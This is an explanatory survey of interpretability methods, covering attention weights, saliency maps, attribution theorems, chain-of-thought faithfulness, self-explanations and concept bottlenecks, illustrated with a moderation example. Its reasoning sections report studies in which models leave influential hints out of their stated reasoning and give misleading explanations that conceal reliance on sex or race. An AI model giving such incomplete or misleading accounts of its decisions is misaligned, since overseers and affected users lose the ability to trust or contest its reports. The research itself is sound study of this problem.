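Attention highlights were popular in the late 2010s, and many papers presented them as a view of the model's reasoning. Jain and Wallace tested that assumption, mainly on recurrent networks, an older design that processes text in sequence. They compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. The rank correlation between attention and gradients, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, was only about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts.

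Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the model alone. In one negative review, the largest weight was on "waste", which looks like a sensible reason. They found another set of weights that emphasized "was" and left the prediction at practically the same value, 0.01. Shuffling the weights typically changed the output by 0.006. They argued that if such different highlights go with the same prediction, neither can be presented as the reason for it. There were exceptions, such as a model that detected diabetes in hospital notes. Changing its attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

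Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but not the argument from altered weights. A model learns its attention weights together with everything else, so weights inserted by hand, separately for each text, aren't weights that any trained model has produced. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought that attention offers *an* explanation, and that a second one doesn't make the first false.

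"Attention is not not Explanation" reports evidence for both sides of the debate over whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. On two news datasets, models with all the attention weights fixed to be equal did almost as well as normal ones (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them), so those datasets can't be used to test whether attention explains decisions. Adversarial models could also be trained to make the same predictions as the normal ones with different attention weights. But when the weights were passed to a simpler model that processed each word in isolation, the original weights were usually much more useful. On film reviews, the simpler model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones.

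Attention weights contain information about which words matter for the task, but a reviewer can't treat them as the only true account of a decision. The experiments used small models with a single attention layer, and the numbers don't apply to current systems. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rested mainly on experiments, and cites later work in which attention's value as an explanation depends heavily on the task. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why researchers should worry about attention when methods designed to measure importance already exist.

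### Highlights that barely depend on the model

Those methods also had problems. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that the highlights explaining a model's decision should change if someone wrecks the model. They worked with image classifiers, where the highlights mark pixels. In one test, they replaced the model's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. In the other, they trained a model on shuffled labels, so it could only memorize its training images and did no better than guessing on new ones.

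Plain gradients changed substantially when the researchers randomized the model's layers, as they should. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM gave nearly the same highlights however many layers were randomized. Those highlights resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a classifier. With integrated gradients, the positive and negative signs were scrambled almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers were randomized, and a person judging by eye could easily have accepted the highlights.

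The results of these tests depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the tests with pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and this time both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed. Failing on one set of images therefore doesn't show that a method is unreliable on all images. The warning about judging by eye still seems right, and it applies to text as well. A program that colored violent words in any comment, without using a model, would also highlight "put down".

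### What the numbers can't settle

Someone refused a loan who sees a large positive number beside "income" will probably conclude that earning more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can fail for a family of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients.

Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and gives an approval score of 0.2 at the baseline income and 0.7 at the applicant's income of 30,000. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between these scores, so income must get +0.5. The score at 35,000 could be 0.8 or 0.6 without changing that number, which depends only on the scores at the baseline and at 30,000. The applicant wants to know how the score changes near 30,000, but the +0.5 depends partly on the score at a baseline far from there.

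The theorem generalizes this. Suppose a user must decide from the attributions whether the score rises or falls with some feature. Consider the user's worst-case chance of being right when the score rises, and the same chance when it falls. For any method that is complete and linear (roughly, one that treats features separately when the model does), these two chances add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The proof constructs pairs of models that behave in opposite ways near the input but get the same attribution.

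Real models might be easier to explain than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and it assumes features that can take many values, so it doesn't directly cover words that are either present or absent. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) separately proves that standard attributions fail even for very simple functions when one group of features is correlated, and it proposes scoring groups of features instead.

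Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a remedy, which is to decide on a question and then run the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. That can take many runs. In one of their examples, finding out whether a model is sensitive to any of ten pixels takes about 20,000. The landlord comment has 16,384 versions with some, all or none of its words missing, but a reviewer with one specific question would need only a few of them.

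### The story that readers add

Readers can misinterpret even a perfectly faithful highlight, according to Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), because they supply their own story about how the model used the words. They may assume that the highlighted words were enough for the decision, that nothing else influenced it, or that the model selected the words first and then made the decision, but the highlight alone doesn't establish any of these.

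In some systems, one component selects words from a text and a second makes the prediction from those words alone. The selected words look like a faithful explanation by design, since the second component has no other input. But the selection itself can hide the cause of a decision. For example, a film review might call a movie about the history of Iran interesting but be "disappointed" that it is so short. The first component might associate "Iran" with negative reviews, predict a negative verdict on that basis, and pass on only "disappointed" because people tend to highlight words like that. A reader would then see an innocent misreading of "disappointed" when the error actually came from a prejudice about Iran.

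This example is fictional, but Jacovi and Goldberg found signs that highlights can contain hidden information. They trained a classifier on only the pattern of marked and unmarked positions, without the words. For one system, it predicted the verdicts on film reviews 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, though they point out that this doesn't prove the system used the pattern. They propose to make a weaker claim about what highlights show. The model first decides from the full text, and a program then finds words that produce the same decision by themselves. For the landlord comment, a reviewer would learn that "people like you should be put down" was enough for removal on its own, but the highlight wouldn't imply that the system had ignored the rest.

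Readers also generalize from one highlight to the next. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, found that such generalizations often failed for a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, "memorable" had a SHAP value of 0.48 and "for" had −0.02, which suggests that the model gives strongly positive words a lot of weight and ignores filler words. Zhou and colleagues tested both rules on other reviews. Words at least as positive as "memorable" reached 0.48 only 3.1 percent of the time. The rule was right in about 90 percent of cases only when it allowed anything from −0.01 to 1, a range so wide that it is almost uninformative. Filler words stayed close to zero only 64 percent of the time. A moderator who has seen "put down" highlighted in a few removals has reason to be equally careful about predicting the next one.

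### What highlights are good for

Highlights are still useful. They are quick to compute: attention weights take almost no extra computation, and even in 2016 LIME could explain a text classifier's decision on a laptop in under three seconds. The marked words also tend to be informative. In *SELFEXPLAIN*, Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues (2021) tested sentiment classifiers that received only the highlighted parts of a text. The classifiers were right 81 percent of the time with words chosen by attention and about 70 percent with words chosen by gradients, compared with 90 percent with the full text. In a hospital note of two thousand words, a rough pointer to the relevant passage could save a reviewer a good deal of time.

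Highlighted words are most useful when they mark something that shouldn't matter. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. A reader can see that this classifier would fail elsewhere without knowing whether its rule was AND or OR. Concluding that a word didn't matter because it wasn't highlighted is much less safe, since a feature with an attribution of zero may still affect the output.

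In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) used SHAP and integrated gradients to study a content moderation classifier's mistakes on comments from news sites. The classifier was 94 percent accurate on 4,000 test comments, but most of those were harmless. Of the 314 comments it flagged as toxic, 118 weren't, and it missed 120 toxic comments. In the wrongly flagged comments they examined, the highlights often concentrated on a single swear word or political term. One of these comments was a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses". The landlord comment, with only "put down" highlighted, would fit this pattern.

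Treating that pattern as an alarm would be risky, though, because Dhara and Sheth also describe correctly flagged comments in which a few insults dominated the highlight, and a real threat may well consist of one terrible phrase. They looked at selected cases and didn't count how often each pattern occurred or test whether the highlights were faithful. A moderator can reasonably treat a lone highlighted phrase as a reason to read the words around it. Highlights help less with the toxic comments that the classifier missed, where Dhara and Sheth found weak scores spread over the whole text.

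## Written rationales and whether they report what drove the decision

A highlight only marks words, while a written rationale can also state how they counted toward the decision and mention an exception that didn't apply. For the landlord comment, a good rationale would be more useful than highlighting "put down", but a bad rationale looks much like a good one.

### Three sources of one sentence

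Suppose the reviewer reads, "The comment threatens a group with violence." Another model may have written that sentence, given only the comment, the policy and the word "remove". The invented moderation system would need a second model for this because it produces no prose itself. The sentence would then be a guess about what caused the decision, though it may be a good one.

A language model that makes a decision may write its rationale afterwards, as a self-explanation that comes too late to affect the decision. But the same weights produced both, so the model may have information about the decision that an outside writer lacks.

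Or the sentence may come from a chain of thought, which the model wrote before its verdict. Only then could the sentence have helped to produce the removal, though it may not have. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describe reasoning as post-hoc if the model produces it after the conclusion is already settled. A chain of thought can be post-hoc even though it comes before the verdict, because a model that was going to answer "remove" regardless would still write some reasoning first.

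### Why all three sound plausible

Language models learn to write from human text, which includes a great many coherent explanations. Later training usually scores their responses one at a time. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for training models to be consistent, write the usual reinforcement-learning objective as

max_θ Σ_x E[reward(x, ŷ)]

where θ stands for the model's weights, x is a prompt and ŷ is the model's response. Each term in the sum scores a response to a single prompt. A rater who sees the landlord comment and the rationale can check that the rationale is clear and fits the policy. The rater can't see that the same model would have kept an almost identical comment, because that response belongs to a different term.

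Training of this kind therefore rewards plausible rationales whether or not they are faithful, both when a model explains its own decision and when another model writes the rationale. Training on chains of thought often rewards a correct final answer instead. This encourages steps that help reach the answer, but it doesn't require the model to write down everything that influenced its answer.

Pres and colleagues propose adding a function φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) that gives two related responses a high joint score when they are consistent with each other. They accept that ordinary training can also produce consistency, given enough data. The training objective therefore explains why reading a rationale more carefully is a poor way to tell whether it is faithful, but it doesn't prove that rationales are unfaithful.

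People's written reasons may have the same weakness. In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) examined 400 gradings of school essays by ten tutors and suggest that the passages the tutors cited may be justifications they found afterwards. The evidence is thin, though. The researchers didn't observe how the tutors decided, but rebuilt the scores with their own formula. It gives a criterion the same value whether the tutor cited one passage for it or five, so deleting one of several passages could hardly have changed the rebuilt score.

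### Planting a hint

To catch a rationale leaving something out, a researcher needs to know at least one thing that really influenced the answer. The planted-hint test supplies it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added features to prompts that pushed models towards particular answers, and the models explained those answers without mentioning the features. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes that history and ran a newer version of the test on twelve open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It works like this:

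1. The tester asks the model a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say C.
2. The tester picks one of the wrong options at random, say B, and adds a hint in its favor. One of the hints reports that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. The model answers again with the hint in place. If it switches from C to B, the tester counts the hint as having influenced the answer, and otherwise drops the case.
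4. A judge reads the chain of thought for each influenced answer and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of hint-influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. Across Young's twelve models, it was 7,161 out of 10,276, or 69.7 percent. A low rate shows that the reasoning often leaves out something that mattered, but a high rate is only weak evidence that the reasoning is complete, because the tester knows about only one influence and the model may have omitted others.

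The best-known figures come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rationales mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time. When reinforcement learning made a model rely on hints more, its rationales still mentioned them in under 2 percent of cases.

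Young's own rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 percent, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests several reasons for the gap: the new hints were more explicit, the judge's criteria for acknowledgement were broader, and the hosted model may have changed in the meantime. The gap shows that a faithfulness rate isn't a fixed property of a model.

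The measured faithfulness rate also depends heavily on the judge. Young scored the same reasoning in two ways. One method searched for phrases such as a mention of the professor and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of models. The other had Claude Sonnet 4 decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For the professor hint, the first method gave a faithfulness rate of 97.3 percent and the second gave 53.9 percent. Presumably many chains of thought mentioned the professor and then gave some other reason for agreeing. A reader who sees the professor's name followed by a page of chemistry will probably think the chemistry decided the answer.

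The models acknowledged some influences more often than others. By Claude's count, they acknowledged using a leaked answer key 79.4 percent of the time, compared with 35.5 percent for a hint that they had supposedly chosen B in an earlier conversation.

A reviewer may not be able to read the chain of thought, and someone who sees only the final answer misses most of the acknowledgements of the hint. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the chains acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young infers that models suppress the acknowledgement. That seems stronger than the evidence supports, since the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a model that does only that has little reason to mention the hint.

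Moderation prompts can contain similar hints. Suppose the prompt for the landlord comment includes a note that 14 users have reported it, and the note causes a language model to remove it. If the model's reasoning discusses only threats, the user will argue about threats in the appeal instead of addressing the reports.

Mayne and colleagues object that leading models increasingly resist planted hints, which leaves few influenced answers for the test to examine. The open-weight models Young tested still followed between 20 and 45 percent of the hints on average, so the test isn't obsolete yet.

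### When the reasoning affects the answer

Besides using hint tests to check whether the text leaves something out, researchers can test whether the text affected the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues did this by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting a mistake into it, then checking whether the answer changed.

In one of their questions, 30 percent of an imaginary population own a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2 percent of the population have at least four. When the researchers changed the 24 to 20 in its reasoning, the model calculated 6 percent, then chose 4.67 percent because 6 wasn't among the options. The written reasoning plainly affected this answer, but its effect varied widely across eight sets of questions. It changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions,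 and more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tie this variation to difficulty. They took questions that a small model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Type of question | Model's normal accuracy | Continuations that followed the error to a wrong answer |
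|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the mathematics problems received altered numbers or operations and the others received misleading statements. Jia and Mu therefore also tried the missing combinations. Misleading statements in the school mathematics problems led to wrong answers only 6.5 percent of the time, while altered numbers in a harder arithmetic task did so 64.5 percent of the time. Difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error. (A DeepSeek model with special training in reasoning followed fewer errors in general, so the percentages won't carry over to every model.)

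Jia and Mu see a problem for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, because the model ignores what it wrote on easy tasks and follows an error on hard tasks before a monitor can step in. Hard tasks are less of a problem for a reviewer, who reads the reasoning after the decision anyway. A false step in the reasoning on a hard task may well have caused the mistake. On easy tasks, a reviewer could refute all of the reasoning without addressing what determined the answer.

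The experiment has two limits. If a model's answer doesn't change after an error is planted in its reasoning, the model may have detected the error and recalculated without writing that down, so the original, correct step may still have mattered. Reasoning that does affect the answer can also be incomplete. In the example of the 14 user reports, the model's discussion of threats might contribute to the removal even though it omits the reports.

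### Steps that look important

Even when the reasoning matters, a reader still has to find the part that mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a step by how much it changes the chance that the model will end up with the answer it eventually gave:

importance = P(same answer | text up to and including the step) − P(same answer | text before the step)

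They estimate each probability by having the model finish the response 50 times from that point. In one geometry problem, the model suspected an error in its setup of the problem and later suspected one in the coordinates of a point. Both steps look like sensible self-checking, but only the later one changed the probability. It uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52 percent to about 94 percent, an importance of 0.42.

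Under 2 percent of steps had a clear effect for the main model in the study. Du and colleagues asked language models to identify these steps from the text, and the best judge scored about a ninth of the maximum that sampling noise allows. Judges trained for the task reached about half the maximum on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10 to 20 percent on correct responses. Du and colleagues didn't test human readers, who might do better, although it isn't obvious what in the text they would go by.

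A step can be logically necessary but unimportant in this sense. If a model would have worked out a certain sum in every one of the 50 attempts, the step that contains it gets an importance of zero, even though the answer depends on it. A reader could reasonably call such a step essential, but would be wrong to think that it changed what the model went on to do.

In a further experiment with planted hints, Du and colleagues gave a very small model 100 anecdotes in which readers broadly agreed that the author had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58 percent of the model's responses contained at least one step with a clear effect on its verdict. With a hint that the author had done nothing wrong, the model agreed with the hint 95 percent of the time, and only 15 percent of its responses contained such a step. The hint had mostly settled the verdict before the reasoning began. Judging conduct in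 an anecdote is closer to content moderation than geometry is, so the result is worrying, even though it comes from one tiny model.

### The case for self-explanations

A rationale can omit an influence and still contain plenty of information about how the model decides. Mayne and colleagues tried to measure that information by testing 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions. Six of their seven datasets came from tables of facts about people, and the models had to predict outcomes such as heart disease, income or whether an employee would soon leave. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

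Five language models, four of them also among the 18 tested, predicted the second answer in each pair with and without the explanation of the first. Explanations from every tested model improved the predictions. With GPT-5.2's explanations, the predictors' average accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.05 percent, which removed about 35 percent of their errors. Across the tested models, the share of errors removed ranged from 11 percent for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37 percent for one of the Gemma 3 models.

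Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much by swapping in explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which write no separate reasoning that they could consult when explaining themselves. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making.

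In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in a sales department would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently she had joined, while Claude's focused on her low pay for someone of her age and education. The researchers then changed her details to give her a higher degree and a few more years at the company. GPT-5.2 switched to predicting that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly anticipated both answers when they saw each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

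That result is impressive, but the average advantage is small compared with the total gain. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain was 35.9 percent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 percent with explanations from other models. In every family, other models given only the question and the answer could provide nearly nine-tenths of the benefit or more. Most of these explanations' value for prediction therefore comes from good general sense about which facts matter, which another model's rationale can also offer.

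The average gain also varied by subject, from 42.8 percent on diabetes to only 6 percent on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. In a smaller test on questions about social stereotypes, the gains for two models were 9.4 and 2.9 percent. Mayne and colleagues didn't test content moderation, but it probably has more in common with the dilemmas than with diabetes.

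### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues classed between 5.8 and 15.1 percent of the explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. Very small models had the highest rates, but GPT-5.2's rate was 7.7 percent and Claude Opus 4.5's was 6.4 percent. An explanation could count even if the predictors were already wrong before reading it, so some may have failed to help rather than misled them.

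In one of the clear cases, GPT-5.2 steered a self-driving car according to the victims' sex and gave a convincing but misleading explanation. When it let four men die rather than swerve into four women, it wrote that keeping to the current path is generally preferable because swerving adds uncertainty and shifts the risk to other people on the road. That reasoning applies equally with the men and women swapped, yet in that version GPT-5.2 swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same reversal after citing a principle against taking active measures to harm people. Anyone contesting GPT-5.2's original choice would have argued about road safety, because nothing in its explanation suggested that sex was a factor.

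In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a White woman who had never married earned more than $50,000. It wrote at length about her occupation and did not mention her race or marital status. When the researchers changed the description to a Black, divorced woman with the same job, the prediction reversed. Because both features changed at once, the case doesn't show which was responsible.

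In the income data, Mayne and colleagues found that highly misleading explanations were no more likely to accompany changes in race, sex or age than other changes. They conclude that models mostly have difficulty describing how they use complicated, relevant facts, such as education, and that the explanations don't generally conceal a bias. This is reassuring about models as a group, but it would not be an answer to the woman in the example if a lender had refused her a loan.

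### What people could predict

Mayne and colleagues used only language models as predictors, but the reviewers of interest here are people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test with 28 volunteers. They saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. With the explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a normalized gain of about 5 percent, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

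Hong and Roth present this as a modest success, which it was for some kinds of follow-up question. But confidence rose far more than accuracy. The study is small, GPT-4 is an old model, and the volunteers may have become surer partly because they were seeing each question for the second time. Even so, a reviewer who feels much better informed after reading a rationale has some reason to distrust that feeling.

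The volunteers' notes help explain the results. They did well when the explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up. Sometimes the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered, and they had to guess. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly inferred from it that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

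Language models taking the same test gained far more than people did, about 15 or 30 points on average depending on the model. On the questions that people also answered, the models' predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The gains Mayne and colleagues reported may therefore overstate how much the same explanations would help a human reviewer.

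Explanations that GPT-4 and the other models wrote after answering helped the language-model judges slightly more than chains of thought did. Mayne and colleagues found something similar with the Qwen 3 models, perhaps because the chains of thought were over five times as long, which made the useful information harder to find. A rationale written before the answer can influence the decision, but that doesn't make it a better guide to the model's next decision.

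### One reviewer and one rationale

A platform deciding whether to show rationales can reasonably go by averages, but the moderator reviewing the landlord comment needs to know whether one particular rationale is misleading. If roughly 8 in 100 are highly misleading, as with GPT-5.2, the moderator can't tell from the average gain whether this is one of them. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing their measure as an average-case one that may not offer enough assurance where safety is critical.

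A few signs might help separate good rationales from bad ones, but they are weak. In Mayne and colleagues' data, explanations improved predictions by 11.9 points when the model declared high confidence and by 4.5 points when it declared low confidence. But the high-confidence answers were right less often (57 percent against 68), so a reviewer who accepted them without checking would miss many mistakes. Shen and colleagues' expert labels showed that a correct answer is also a weak sign. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured how much each step depended on earlier text other than the steps that logically support it. Reasoning that was unfaithful by this measure tended to occur with uncertainty about the answer, but was only weakly or inconsistently linked to whether the answer was right.

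Testing what the rationale implies is more informative, as the researchers did by swapping the men and the women. Suppose the moderator resubmits the landlord comment as "My landlord sent me this threat: 'people like you should be put down'. Is that legal?" The invented system now scores reported speech at 0.58 and keeps the comment. The threatening words remain and refer to the same people, so "The comment threatens a group with violence" can't have been the whole reason for the removal.

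That sentence meets two of the four conditions of challenge regardless of its source, because it is specific and the reviewer can check it. The other two conditions are whether the model used what the sentence names and what would follow if it were false. If another model wrote the sentence, it is no evidence on either point, while an explanation from the model that made the decision is a slightly better-informed guess.

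If the sentence comes from a chain of thought, it may have contributed to the removal, and someone who can run the model can test that. They could replace it with "The writer is quoting a threat from their landlord", let the model continue 50 times and count how often it still answers "remove". If removals become rare, the original sentence mattered, and correcting it usually prevents removal. The user who wrote the comment can't run that test, so even if they prove that the sentence is false, the platform can reply that it would have removed the comment anyway.

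## Explanations that show intermediate concepts

A concept bottleneck makes it much harder for a platform to dismiss a proven error by saying that it would have removed the comment anyway. In this design, the model first scores the input on a set of named concepts, then computes its decision from those scores and nothing else:

c = g(x), y = f(c)

Here x is the input, g is the part of the model that scores it, c is the list of scores, and f turns the scores into the decision y. In the invented moderation system, g scores the landlord comment 0.92 for threat, 0.81 for aim and 0.35 for reported speech, and f is the rule with three conditions. Because f receives only the scores, two comments with the same three scores always get the same decision, even if their wording is very different.

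Koh and colleagues proposed concept bottlenecks in 2020 for classifying images, and other researchers later adapted them to text. In the classic version, developers choose the concepts in advance and people label examples of each one. A platform would need people to mark which comments contain reported speech and which break the policy.

### Correcting a score

Suppose a reviewer decides that the landlord comment's reported-speech score should be about 0.90. An engineer changes the score from 0.35 to 0.90, keeps the other two scores the same and runs f again. Removal requires a reported-speech score below 0.50, so the comment now stays up. Researchers call this kind of change an intervention.

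An intervention changes only one score, so it is a more precise test than rewording the comment and resubmitting it, which could change all three at once.

The 0.90 is still only the reviewer's judgement, and somebody could dispute it. The correction doesn't fix g, which may well score the next quoted threat 0.35 too.

### Concepts that a model contains but may not use

Most deployed models have no bottleneck, but researchers can still look for concepts inside them. Kim and colleagues introduced a well-known method in 2018 called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. To study reported speech in an opaque moderation model, a researcher would take these steps:

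1. Collect comments that quote somebody and comments that don't, and record the model's internal representation of each.
2. Find the direction v in the representations that best separates the two groups.
3. For each comment that the model removes, calculate the slope of the removal score in the direction v. The TCAV score is the share of these comments with a positive slope.

Finding the direction doesn't show that the model uses it. Suppose a toy model represents each comment with two numbers, one for threat and one for quotation, and uses only the threat number as its removal score. The researcher could read quotation off the second number perfectly, but changing that number would never change a decision. A reviewer told only that the model "detects reported speech" might wrongly conclude that it makes an exception for quotations.

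In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) object to TCAV and similar methods because a concept that researchers find after training can be meaningful even if the model's final step ignores it. The slope in TCAV's last step partly addresses this objection, since it would be zero for the toy model. But the TCAV score describes a whole class of decisions, so it can't explain why the model removed one particular comment. The direction v may also capture something that merely tends to accompany reported speech, such as quotation marks.

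### Leakage and missing concepts

Putting the concepts on the decision path creates a different problem when developers train g and f together to make correct decisions. Because g learns to produce whatever scores lead to those decisions, the scores may not measure what their names suggest. A concept score can include information about the correct decision that isn't part of the concept, which is called leakage.

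Suppose the moderation system receives 100 comments that all score above 0.60 for both threat and aim. None of them quotes anybody. Eighty are real threats and 20 are jokes between friends ("I'll kill you at chess tonight"), which the platform wants to keep.

| Version of g | Reported-speech score for the 80 threats | Reported-speech score for the 20 jokes | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 80 of 100 |
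| Leaky | 0.05 | 0.55 | 100 of 100 |

The accurate version removes everything, including the jokes. The leaky version gets every decision right, but only by scoring the jokes as reported speech, which they aren't. Suppose a reviewer notices that a joke contains no quotation and corrects its score from 0.55 to 0.05. The correction is right about the concept, but it makes the system remove a comment that should stay up. A leaky score seems to meet the conditions of challenge because it is specific and easy to check, but its label doesn't quite describe what the model used.

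Leakage may also be too small for a reviewer to notice. If f is a formula that uses the exact scores, it could learn to keep comments that score 0.09 and remove those that score 0.05.

Developers can reduce the problem by training g only on people's labels for each concept and fitting f afterwards, so that g never learns from the removal decisions. f could still use small accidental differences in the scores. Rounding every score to yes or no would remove the difference between 0.05 and 0.09, but not the one between 0.05 and 0.55. An auditor can also test for leakage by taking comments that people agree contain no reported speech and checking whether the score still predicts the right decision. The leaky score in the table predicts it perfectly.

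The scores leaked because the system has no concept for joking. When a set of concepts is incomplete, either some decisions will be wrong or the scores must carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Adding "joke" would fix these 20 comments, but nobody can list in advance everything that might matter about a comment. Some developers therefore have a language model propose the concepts. Others add a skip connection, which carries information from the input to the decision without passing through the concepts. This can recover accuracy, but the scores then no longer determine the decision, so the platform can again say that it would have removed the comment anyway.

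### Letting the model find its own concepts

Ranjbar and colleagues avoid the need for a list by letting the model learn its concepts during training. They attach a small module, a gated concept adapter, to each of several layers of an ordinary language model. A prediction then takes four steps:

1. At each of these layers, the module compresses the internal representation of every token and converts it into a set of concept values. There are 56 per layer in the model for emotions and 40 in the one for toxicity.
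2. A gate multiplies each value by a number between 0 and 1, which can almost switch a concept off for a particular token.
3. A weighted average over the tokens gives one summary per layer, and a second weighted average combines the layers. The second set of weights differs for each label, such as "insult" or "threat".
4. The model multiplies each combined concept value by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the label's score.

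The adapters make only the final step of the computation readable, because only that step is restricted to concept values. The layers still pass their full representations to one another, so the rest of the computation is as opaque as before.

Because the label's score is a sum, a reviewer can see how much each concept in each layer contributed:

support = a × c × w

where a is the weight of the layer, c is the concept's value and w is its weight for the label. A concept with a value of 2 and a weight of 0.6, in a layer with a weight of 0.5, adds 0.6 to the score. A negative value with a negative weight also raises the score.

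The model learns the concepts without labels for them. Training rewards correct predictions and penalizes the model for spreading its evidence over many concepts or using several for the same thing. After training, the researchers collect the phrases that activate each concept most strongly, two language models propose names for it, and a third chooses between the names.

Many of the names are poor. In an automated audit of 300 concepts, 65 percent of the names met a strict standard for matching the phrases behind them, and for the toxicity model only 62 percent did. One toxicity concept had "Anti-Muslim sentiment" in its name, although the phrases that activated it were mostly crude sexual language. A moderator who saw that name beside a removed comment would look for the wrong offence. Ranjbar and colleagues correctly reply that the names are aids to inspection and play no part in the prediction,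 but a busy reviewer will read the name. Showing the underlying phrases next to it would help.

### What the concepts cost and what removing them shows

To test whether the model relies on its concepts, Ranjbar and colleagues set the concepts with the most support to zero and recomputed the prediction, then did the same with an equal number of random concepts. The table gives the results and each model's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model catches (1 is perfect). The unconstrained models are the same language models without a bottleneck.

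| Task | F1, unconstrained | F1, with concepts | Fall in probability, top concepts removed | Fall in probability, random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 emotions, average | 0.523 | 0.459 | 0.283 | 0.001 |
| Toxicity, main label | 0.716 | 0.708 | 0.347 | 0.003 |
| Toxicity, average of six labels | 0.594 | 0.579 | 0.235 | 0.0001 |

Accuracy fell noticeably for emotions but only slightly for toxicity, where a platform might accept the loss. Among the emotion labels, F1 fell by an average of 0.124 for those with fewer than 100 test examples and by 0.029 for the most common ones. Most of the loss was avoidable. Average F1 reached 0.509 when the researchers trained an ordinary model on the task, froze it and then added the concept modules.

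The removal test is easier to pass than it looks. The researchers rank concepts by how much they contribute to the label's score, so removing the top-ranked ones will almost certainly do more damage than removing random ones, most of which contribute next to nothing. A control model for emotions, trained without any of the penalties meant to produce tidy concepts, showed a larger gap between the two falls (0.368) than the main model did (0.282). Ranjbar and colleagues say the test shows that the model relies on the selected concepts, but doesn't prove that each one is a clean human concept or that human-interpretable concepts account for all of the model's behavior.

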